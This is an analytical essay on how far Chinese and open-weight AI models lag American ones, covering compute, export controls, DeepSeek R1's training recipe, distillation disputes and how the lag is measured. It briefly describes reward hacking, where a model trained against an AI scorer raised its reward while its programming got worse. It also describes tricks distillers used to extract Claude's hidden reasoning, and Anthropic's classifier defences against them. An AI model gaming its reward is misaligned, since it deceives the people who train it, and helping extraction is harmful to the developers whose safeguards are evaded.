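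- **Load balancing.** In a mixture of experts, some parts can get too many tokens while others sit idle. Developers usually penalise this during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced it with a small adjustment to each expert's selection score, which goes down when the expert is overloaded and up when it has too little to do.
- **Eight-bit arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster calculation than 16-bit ones. It described V3 as the first proof that this works for an extremely large model.
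- **Overlapping work.** The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100, the Nvidia chip on which it is based. DeepSeek arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid most of the delay.

The report also describes training V3 to predict several tokens at once, which improved its scores. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert judged V3 extremely good for its compute but noted that some engineers doubted how much of the report was new.

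Whether V3 beat the trend depends on the model it is compared with. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. If efficiency triples each year, matching GPT-4 should by then have taken about 6.8 times less compute, and V3 took about 6.4 times less. Since V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, it was ahead of the trend, but not far ahead.

V3 performed as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or better with about a tenth of the compute, only five months later, when the trend would predict a saving of about 1.6 times. But Llama was inefficient, which made it easier to match with less compute. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argued that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model may fall sixtyfold a year. A commenter replied that the result depended on a few inefficient models, including Llama 3.1 405B, but accepted that developers can quickly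 match such a model with much less compute. That is useful for forecasting followers, who need only match the leader's model, however inefficient it is.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, so a chip shortage may matter more for future research than it did for V3.

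### Whether compute still decides who leads

Someone who accepts everything about V3 could still argue that the companies with the most compute will stay ahead. Epoch AI tested this in *Keeping up with the GPTs* by examining whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch AI doubts that a poorer company can compensate by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, because experiments need compute and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, the laws relating their performance to compute, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

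Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a copier still has to work out which details matter and complete a training run, and the leaders can copy its advances too. Epoch AI thinks that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the side with less compute most, perhaps enough to cut the compute needed several-fold. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier and that these shortcuts probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it says its evidence is limited.

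This is a good argument about who leads, but it implies less about the lag than it seems to. If two developers use equally good methods and grow at the same rate, the one with less compute reaches the other's present level once its effective compute has grown by the size of the gap:

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 11 months, and one with a hundredth by about 22 months. Halving the follower's compute adds only a little over three months. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, a very large difference in chips can go with a fairly small difference in time. The growth rates are rough, however, and a skill that needs a new kind of training may not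 follow the formula at all.

R1 came out four months after o1 and used perhaps a tenth of the compute. For a gap that large, the formula gives a lag of eleven months. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only about 2.3 times. Unless the guess about o1's compute is far too high, DeepSeek must have made up the rest of the gap with better methods, some of its own and some learned from others.

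### What chip controls change

R1 is a poor test of export controls. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before the restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder. Controls also take time to work, because a company can keep using the chips it already has.

China's own chips are a weak substitute for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign-made memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and its chips will trail by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese software for AI chips is also unstable and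 poorly documented, so Epoch AI, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

A small share of the world's chips can be enough to train one strong model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about forty times the number of chips that trained V3. In theory, it could repeat V3's two-month run in a day and a half. Real performance would be lower, and a frontier model now takes far more compute than V3 did. But a forecaster who looked only at national totals would miss how much one company can do with a concentrated supply of chips.

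Export policy can quickly change China's supply of computing power. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling also adds to the supply. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, values the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At around $40,000 each, Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B300, that would be 250,000 chips, with roughly the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

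Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. It also extends licensing to chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

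### Signs of a slowdown in November 2026

The new rule and a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips led to a run of gloomy reports about Chinese AI. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that the US government was restricting chips while American developers clamped down on the use of their models' outputs. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business before a recovery in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

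These reports support the premise up to a point. If the lag grew from four months to nine, the formula implies that Chinese developers would lose nearly two thirds of their effective compute relative to the leaders. That would hurt the companies severely but still leave them less than a year behind. The reports are also predictions, only days or weeks old, and delays at Tencent need not mean delays at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that the shortage gives Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips, so the long-term effect could be to narrow the lag.

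The lag could also widen without any new controls. American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies cannot match, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that the American companies may use their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said the gap may already be growing.

The CSIS commentary predicted that a chip shortage would stop Chinese companies from offering their services around the world, because serving millions of customers takes a great deal of computing. A shortage limits the use of open-weight models less. Once the weights are public, people outside China can run them on their own or rented chips, which US controls on China may not affect.

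Compute is therefore a good guide to who will cross a threshold first, and outsiders can track it years ahead through satellite images and company accounts. It poorly predicts how soon others will follow, because that depends on the logarithm of the compute gap and on how much the followers can learn from the leader. If a new export control halves Chinese computing power, a forecaster should expect a Chinese model to cross the threshold about three months later than previously forecast, and should widen the range around that date by more than three months.

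## The assumption that new training methods stay secret

Based on compute alone, DeepSeek should have taken about eleven months to match o1, but it took four. Good methods probably explain much of the difference, yet US-centred forecasts assumed that the leading companies would keep the best methods secret.

OpenAI tried to keep its method for training o1 secret. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it revealed that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could teach a language model to reason, but it did not explain how the training worked. The research behind o1 had taken OpenAI years. DeepSeek released R1 within 130 days of o1-preview, with a paper that set out its own method step by step.

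### Rewards that a program can calculate

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to predict text. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

A program then scored each attempt. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code against a set of tests. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong answer received 0. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning said.

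The question bank contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, according to the supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

DeepSeek could have used another AI model to do the scoring, but a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek used an AI scorer for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

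The method therefore works best where a program can check the result. This is possible for many attacks on software, but not for laboratory protocols, because someone has to carry them out to see whether they work.

### Group relative policy optimization

A reward is useful only in comparison with what the model usually achieves. Proximal policy optimization, the standard method at the time, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had described earlier in 2024, does without the second model. The model in training answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the standard of comparison. The advantage of answer *i* is

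Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. All four follow the required format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

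- Advantage of the correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- Advantage of each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the first answer a little more likely and those of the other three a little less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

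A model that never solves a hard problem has no correct answers to learn from. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no real improvement on AIME, a school mathematics competition. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The training method worked once DeepSeek switched to larger models. Other developers no longer have to train a large model first, because they can download V3-Base.

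GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. In each step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek had set no reward for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and the model reviewed its own work more often.

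### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on the results.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
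3. It had the resulting model write many more solutions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered ordinary requests, for which AI models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

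| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics. The four stages of R1's training mainly made the model easier to use, since R1-Zero already reasoned well. A forecaster interested in dangerous capabilities should care more about the simpler R1-Zero recipe, because someone who wants a model for a crime can tolerate output that mixes languages.

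### Smaller models trained on R1's examples

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It used no reinforcement learning on these six models. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

DeepSeek compared this kind of distillation with trial and error. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model of the same size trained only on the examples scored 72.6%.

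The examples average about 5,400 tokens each and total 4.3 billion, which is 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Once a strong reasoning model exists, other models can learn much of its skill from a fairly small sample of its output.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It used OpenAI's published figures for most tests because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

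| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 75% | 80% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

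AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead over o1 on that test amounts to about a fifth of one problem. AIME 2025 is better evidence because it was held after R1 was trained, so its problems cannot have been in the training data. o1 led on that test by less than one problem in fifteen. R1 was furthest behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall more than reasoning.

DeepSeek had thus matched the new skill, at least in mathematics and contest programming, 34 days after the date of the o1 version in the table. It was still behind in some other areas.

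### Why DeepSeek could follow so quickly

DeepSeek had a head start on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Second Thoughts in early 2025 that this had been an obvious direction for some time, and that DeepSeek's 2024 papers showed the company was pursuing it.

Hendrycks, however, thought OpenAI's demonstration mattered most, because it led other companies to form teams to replicate o1. Some details had also leaked through conversations in San Francisco. A team that knew roughly what to try and which dead ends to avoid would probably need a few months. Altman had similarly written in December 2024 that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works.

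On this account, OpenAI revealed the most valuable part of its secret by releasing o1. Epoch AI notes that several developers besides DeepSeek released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less compute. That would be surprising if each had needed OpenAI's exact training method.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that copying o1 had been easy but expected this to change soon. He argued that several companies could afford reasoning training for the moment because it was still at an early, cheap stage. It has since become far more expensive, but nearly two years later open-weight models are still only about four months behind on average.

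DeepSeek could also have copied o1 more directly by training on its outputs. In a test reported in the Nature supplement, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a comparable version without this training. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve reasoning without any text from o1, but the test does not rule out that DeepSeek used such text for R1.

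DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add this text on purpose. Ordinary users of o1 saw only summaries of its reasoning, so querying the model would not have revealed the full chains of thought. Second Thoughts mentions a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained them anyway, but found nothing to support it. Unless better evidence turns up, the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek worked out the method itself after o1 showed that one existed.

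R1's publication then spared other companies even that effort. DeepSeek also described the approaches that had failed. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" among researchers using reinforcement learning. A forecaster who expects American companies to keep their methods secret also has to ask whether every company that rediscovers a method will keep it secret too.

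### What American companies allege

The dispute over distillation is about training on another model's outputs, not about borrowing ideas. Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal technique but objects when rivals use it on Claude without permission, often through fake accounts.

The accusations began soon after R1, when Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data. They became more specific in 2026:

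- In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as reported by Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.
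- In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.
- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

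Anthropic published its largest figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports them over periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
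| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

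Anthropic's figures come from its own traffic, so they are good evidence that somebody was using Claude on an enormous scale. Outsiders cannot check who controlled the accounts or how the replies were used. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work, since Chinese programmers like using Claude. American security agencies say, for example, that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to develop its own software.

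### The official case on R1

The strongest official claim appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September 2026. The agencies describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and write that DeepSeek used it to train R1 and V3.

The agencies' evidence on R1 is weak. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had clearly come out before R1. Neither is a reasoning model, and o1 is missing from the list. The list does include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period they give. They may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. If so, the list has little to do with how DeepSeek matched o1.

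The case against Moonshot is more plausible, but the dates limit how much distillation could have contributed to K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. Most of K3's training was probably over when Fable 5 came out, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the final stages. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

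Distillation could still matter a lot in those final stages. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude, over twenty times the amount in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. But Epoch's evidence that distillation reduces compute several-fold is patchy, and the savings vary widely between tests. None of the accusers has published a measurement of how much worse a Chinese model would have been without outputs from American models.

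### Measures against distillation

The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers. The government also threatened sanctions and a ban on Chinese models, which Beijing called "technological bullying".

Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the part that distillers want most. To test how much this matters, it trained models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning makes the distilled model worse, but distillers can still train a capable coding model from summaries alone.

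Distillers had tried to get around the summaries, for instance by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic now detects such requests with programs called classifiers, which it says block fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. New API accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with Anthropic's latest models, which had been another way to get at the reasoning. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and resumed charging for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

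In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, from early evidence, that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99% as a result. The estimate can cover only the distillation that Anthropic detects, and distillers have a strong reason to become harder to detect. They can also switch to a less careful company. Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing these customers, and a competitor may prefer to keep them.

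### Whether a follower can overtake

Epoch AI argues that copying inventions or training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that only its own inventions can take it past the frontier. This is more careful than the common inference that a developer who learns from a leader can never overtake it. But a company that has caught up needs a smaller invention to get ahead than one that is still behind.

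All of DeepSeek's distilled models scored below R1, their teacher, on AIME, which fits the simple inference that a student stays behind its teacher. But they were trained only by imitation, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. R1 is a better test because it learned from examples that came from R1-Zero and then continued by trial and error. It overtook R1-Zero in programming contests, with a rating of 2029 against 1444, but fell behind on doctoral-level science, with 71.5% against 75.8%. A student can therefore overtake its teacher if it also has another way to find out which answers are right.

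A follower can also learn from several leading models. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If each of these is best at something different, a model trained on all of their outputs might beat any one of them on a broad test without being best at any one task.

A forecaster should give a small but nonzero probability to a Chinese company crossing a dangerous capability threshold first. That probability should be higher for skills that a program can check, such as exploiting software, because a company that is behind can keep improving at them without a stronger model to learn from.

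Distillation also depends on what the leading company makes available. A follower cannot query a model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses only internally, and it will get few useful replies on topics that safeguards block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weaker results in cyberattack. The safeguards may not be fully effective, though, since Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

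### If Chinese developers lose access

How the lag changes depends on how followers have been learning. If DeepSeek matched o1 mainly because it knew that a reasoning model was possible, banning its accounts would have made little difference. In that case, the lag should be measured from when a leader first demonstrates a new ability, and R1 suggests that a well-prepared follower needs about four months from then. For distillation, the lag should be measured from the later date when the follower gets access to the model.

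To estimate the effect of losing access, suppose that distillation saves a follower a factor *s* in compute, and that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation of the lag. Without distillation, the lag grows by

extra lag in years = log(s) / log(12)

A twofold saving equals 3.3 months, a threefold saving 5.3 months, and a fivefold saving 7.8 months. Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving falls within this range. If Chinese developers lost all access to American outputs, a four-month lag would grow to between seven and twelve months. Ahmed's November 2026 estimate of up to nine months, published when both chips and access were getting scarcer, lies within that range.

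A complete loss of access is unlikely. If Anthropic's measures cut a collection of 100 billion tokens by 90%, 10 billion would remain, more than twice what DeepSeek used for its distilled models. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used. Developers would also keep the data they have already collected, and they can learn from each other's open-weight models. The agencies' list of models for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that people can keep using even if their accounts are banned.

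A forecaster might therefore add two or three months to the expected date of an open-weight crossing, and allow for as many as eight. The extra delay applies only to models whose final training began after the measures took effect. Chinese models released in late 2026 may still benefit from data from before then, so a short lag in December 2026 is not yet evidence that the measures have failed.

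## The assumption that open-weight models trail by a year or more

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, so a forecaster could reasonably expect about a year's warning before open models matched a new closed-model capability. By 2026, most estimates of the lag in general ability ranged from two to ten months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, until Kimi K3 came out in July, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

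The estimates disagree partly because people measure different things and call all of them "the gap".

### What the lag measures

For any level of performance,

lag = date of the first open-weight model at that level − date of the first closed model at that level

If R1 was the first open-weight model at o1-preview's level, for example, the lag at that level was 130 days.

The lag is known only for levels that an open-weight model has already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that combines many tests, and the best open-weight model scored 337. The lag at 368 is therefore not yet known. An average of past lags leaves out levels that open-weight models have not yet reached, and some of those may turn out to have the longest lags.

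scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best Chinese or open-weight model. The forward-looking gap is how long that model's successors will take to reach today's closed frontier. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its launch. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

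All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model was released. Counting from the end of training would make the lag longer, because companies often have a model for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

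People often confuse the lag between open and closed models with the lag between Chinese and American ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On the same index, open-weight models lagged by about half as long on average between January 2023 and October 2025.

The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag differ partly because not all open-weight models are Chinese. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch AI's index. This brought the open-weight lag to zero for a while but did not change the Chinese lag. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, so they count only towards the Chinese lag.

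The two lags have since become much more alike because most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For now, a forecaster trying to date the first open-weight crossing can mostly watch Chinese developers, though that could change if an American company with far more chips published its best model.

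### How 64 days became 93

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, on 1 September. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, 29 days after Kimi's release, so Raschka put the lag at 64 + 29 = 93 days, although neither model had changed.

The lag of the best open-weight model therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a better one comes out. Suppose that every new leader is *L* days behind on release and that a new one appears every *g* days. The lag on an average day is then

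average lag = L + g / 2

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out 100 days apart. If open-weight leaders kept appearing at that interval, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 50 = 114 days, or nearly four months, because the lag grows until the next release. Headlines usually report the lag on release day, when it is smallest.

The release-day figure also understates how long open-weight models take to reach a given level. At K3.1 Pro's own score of 337, the lag was 64 days. K3.1 Pro also beat the score of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and the lag at that level was 148 days unless another open-weight model had already beaten it. The lag is always shortest at an open-weight model's own score, because that is the highest level it reaches and closed models reached the lower levels earlier. A dangerous capability threshold could lie anywhere between the scores of one open-weight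 leader and the next, so the lag at the threshold will usually be longer than the release-day figure.

### Points and months

A gap in test scores is also different from a gap in time. From January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To convert points into months, divide by the speed at which the frontier rises:

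lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so eight points correspond to 6.9 months of progress. Non-reasoning models gained only six points a year, and at that rate eight points would take 16 months. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's models gain 25 points a year, so eight points would take them 3.8 months.

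The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even when the followers are as far behind in ability as before. It can also be long when the followers are nearly level in ability. In late 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period. GPT-4o was more than seven months old by then, but OpenAI had designed it mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter, so the frontier had hardly moved.

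### Epoch AI's three months and four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that open-weight models had reached, Epoch measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it, then averaged these gaps.

The May 2026 update used a different method and estimated the lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

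That rule favours open-weight models, because one that is probably a little worse than a closed model still counts as its equal if the difference could be chance. The earlier estimate used a similar rule and treated DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six, which is close to the 6.9 months implied by the eight-point gap.

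The increase from 3.5 months to four is too small to show that the lag grew, given the change of method and the width of the first interval. Epoch AI also says the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and because the index leaves out some of the closed developers' strongest models, which have too few published results to be included.

### Public and private questions

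A public benchmark is a test whose questions anyone can look up, so a model may have been trained on them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, since training data includes much of the web. Developers can also train on exercises that closely resemble a well-known test without copying its questions. Either way, the score rises more than the underlying ability does. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret to prevent this.

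A study posted on the forum LessWrong compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each one. This gave about 110 measurements of the lag. In 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

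Contamination is the obvious explanation for the difference, but several flaws in the data could make the difference look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store any data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models reach thresholds early. Testers also usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold by luck.

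These flaws probably do not account for the whole difference. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, offers a more ordinary reason in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring), and Chinese companies later buy the same environments at a steep discount. Followers can keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that resembles a popular test. Lambert presumes that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he calls it naive to explain their results by that alone.

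### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American ones. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it scored 93.1% against 91.8% for GPT-5, which was three months old. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2% against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months old. So the lag was probably under three months in competition mathematics and over five in software engineering.

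CAISI (2026) combined all the subjects into one estimate for DeepSeek V4, which was released in April 2026. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which put V4 eight months behind. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

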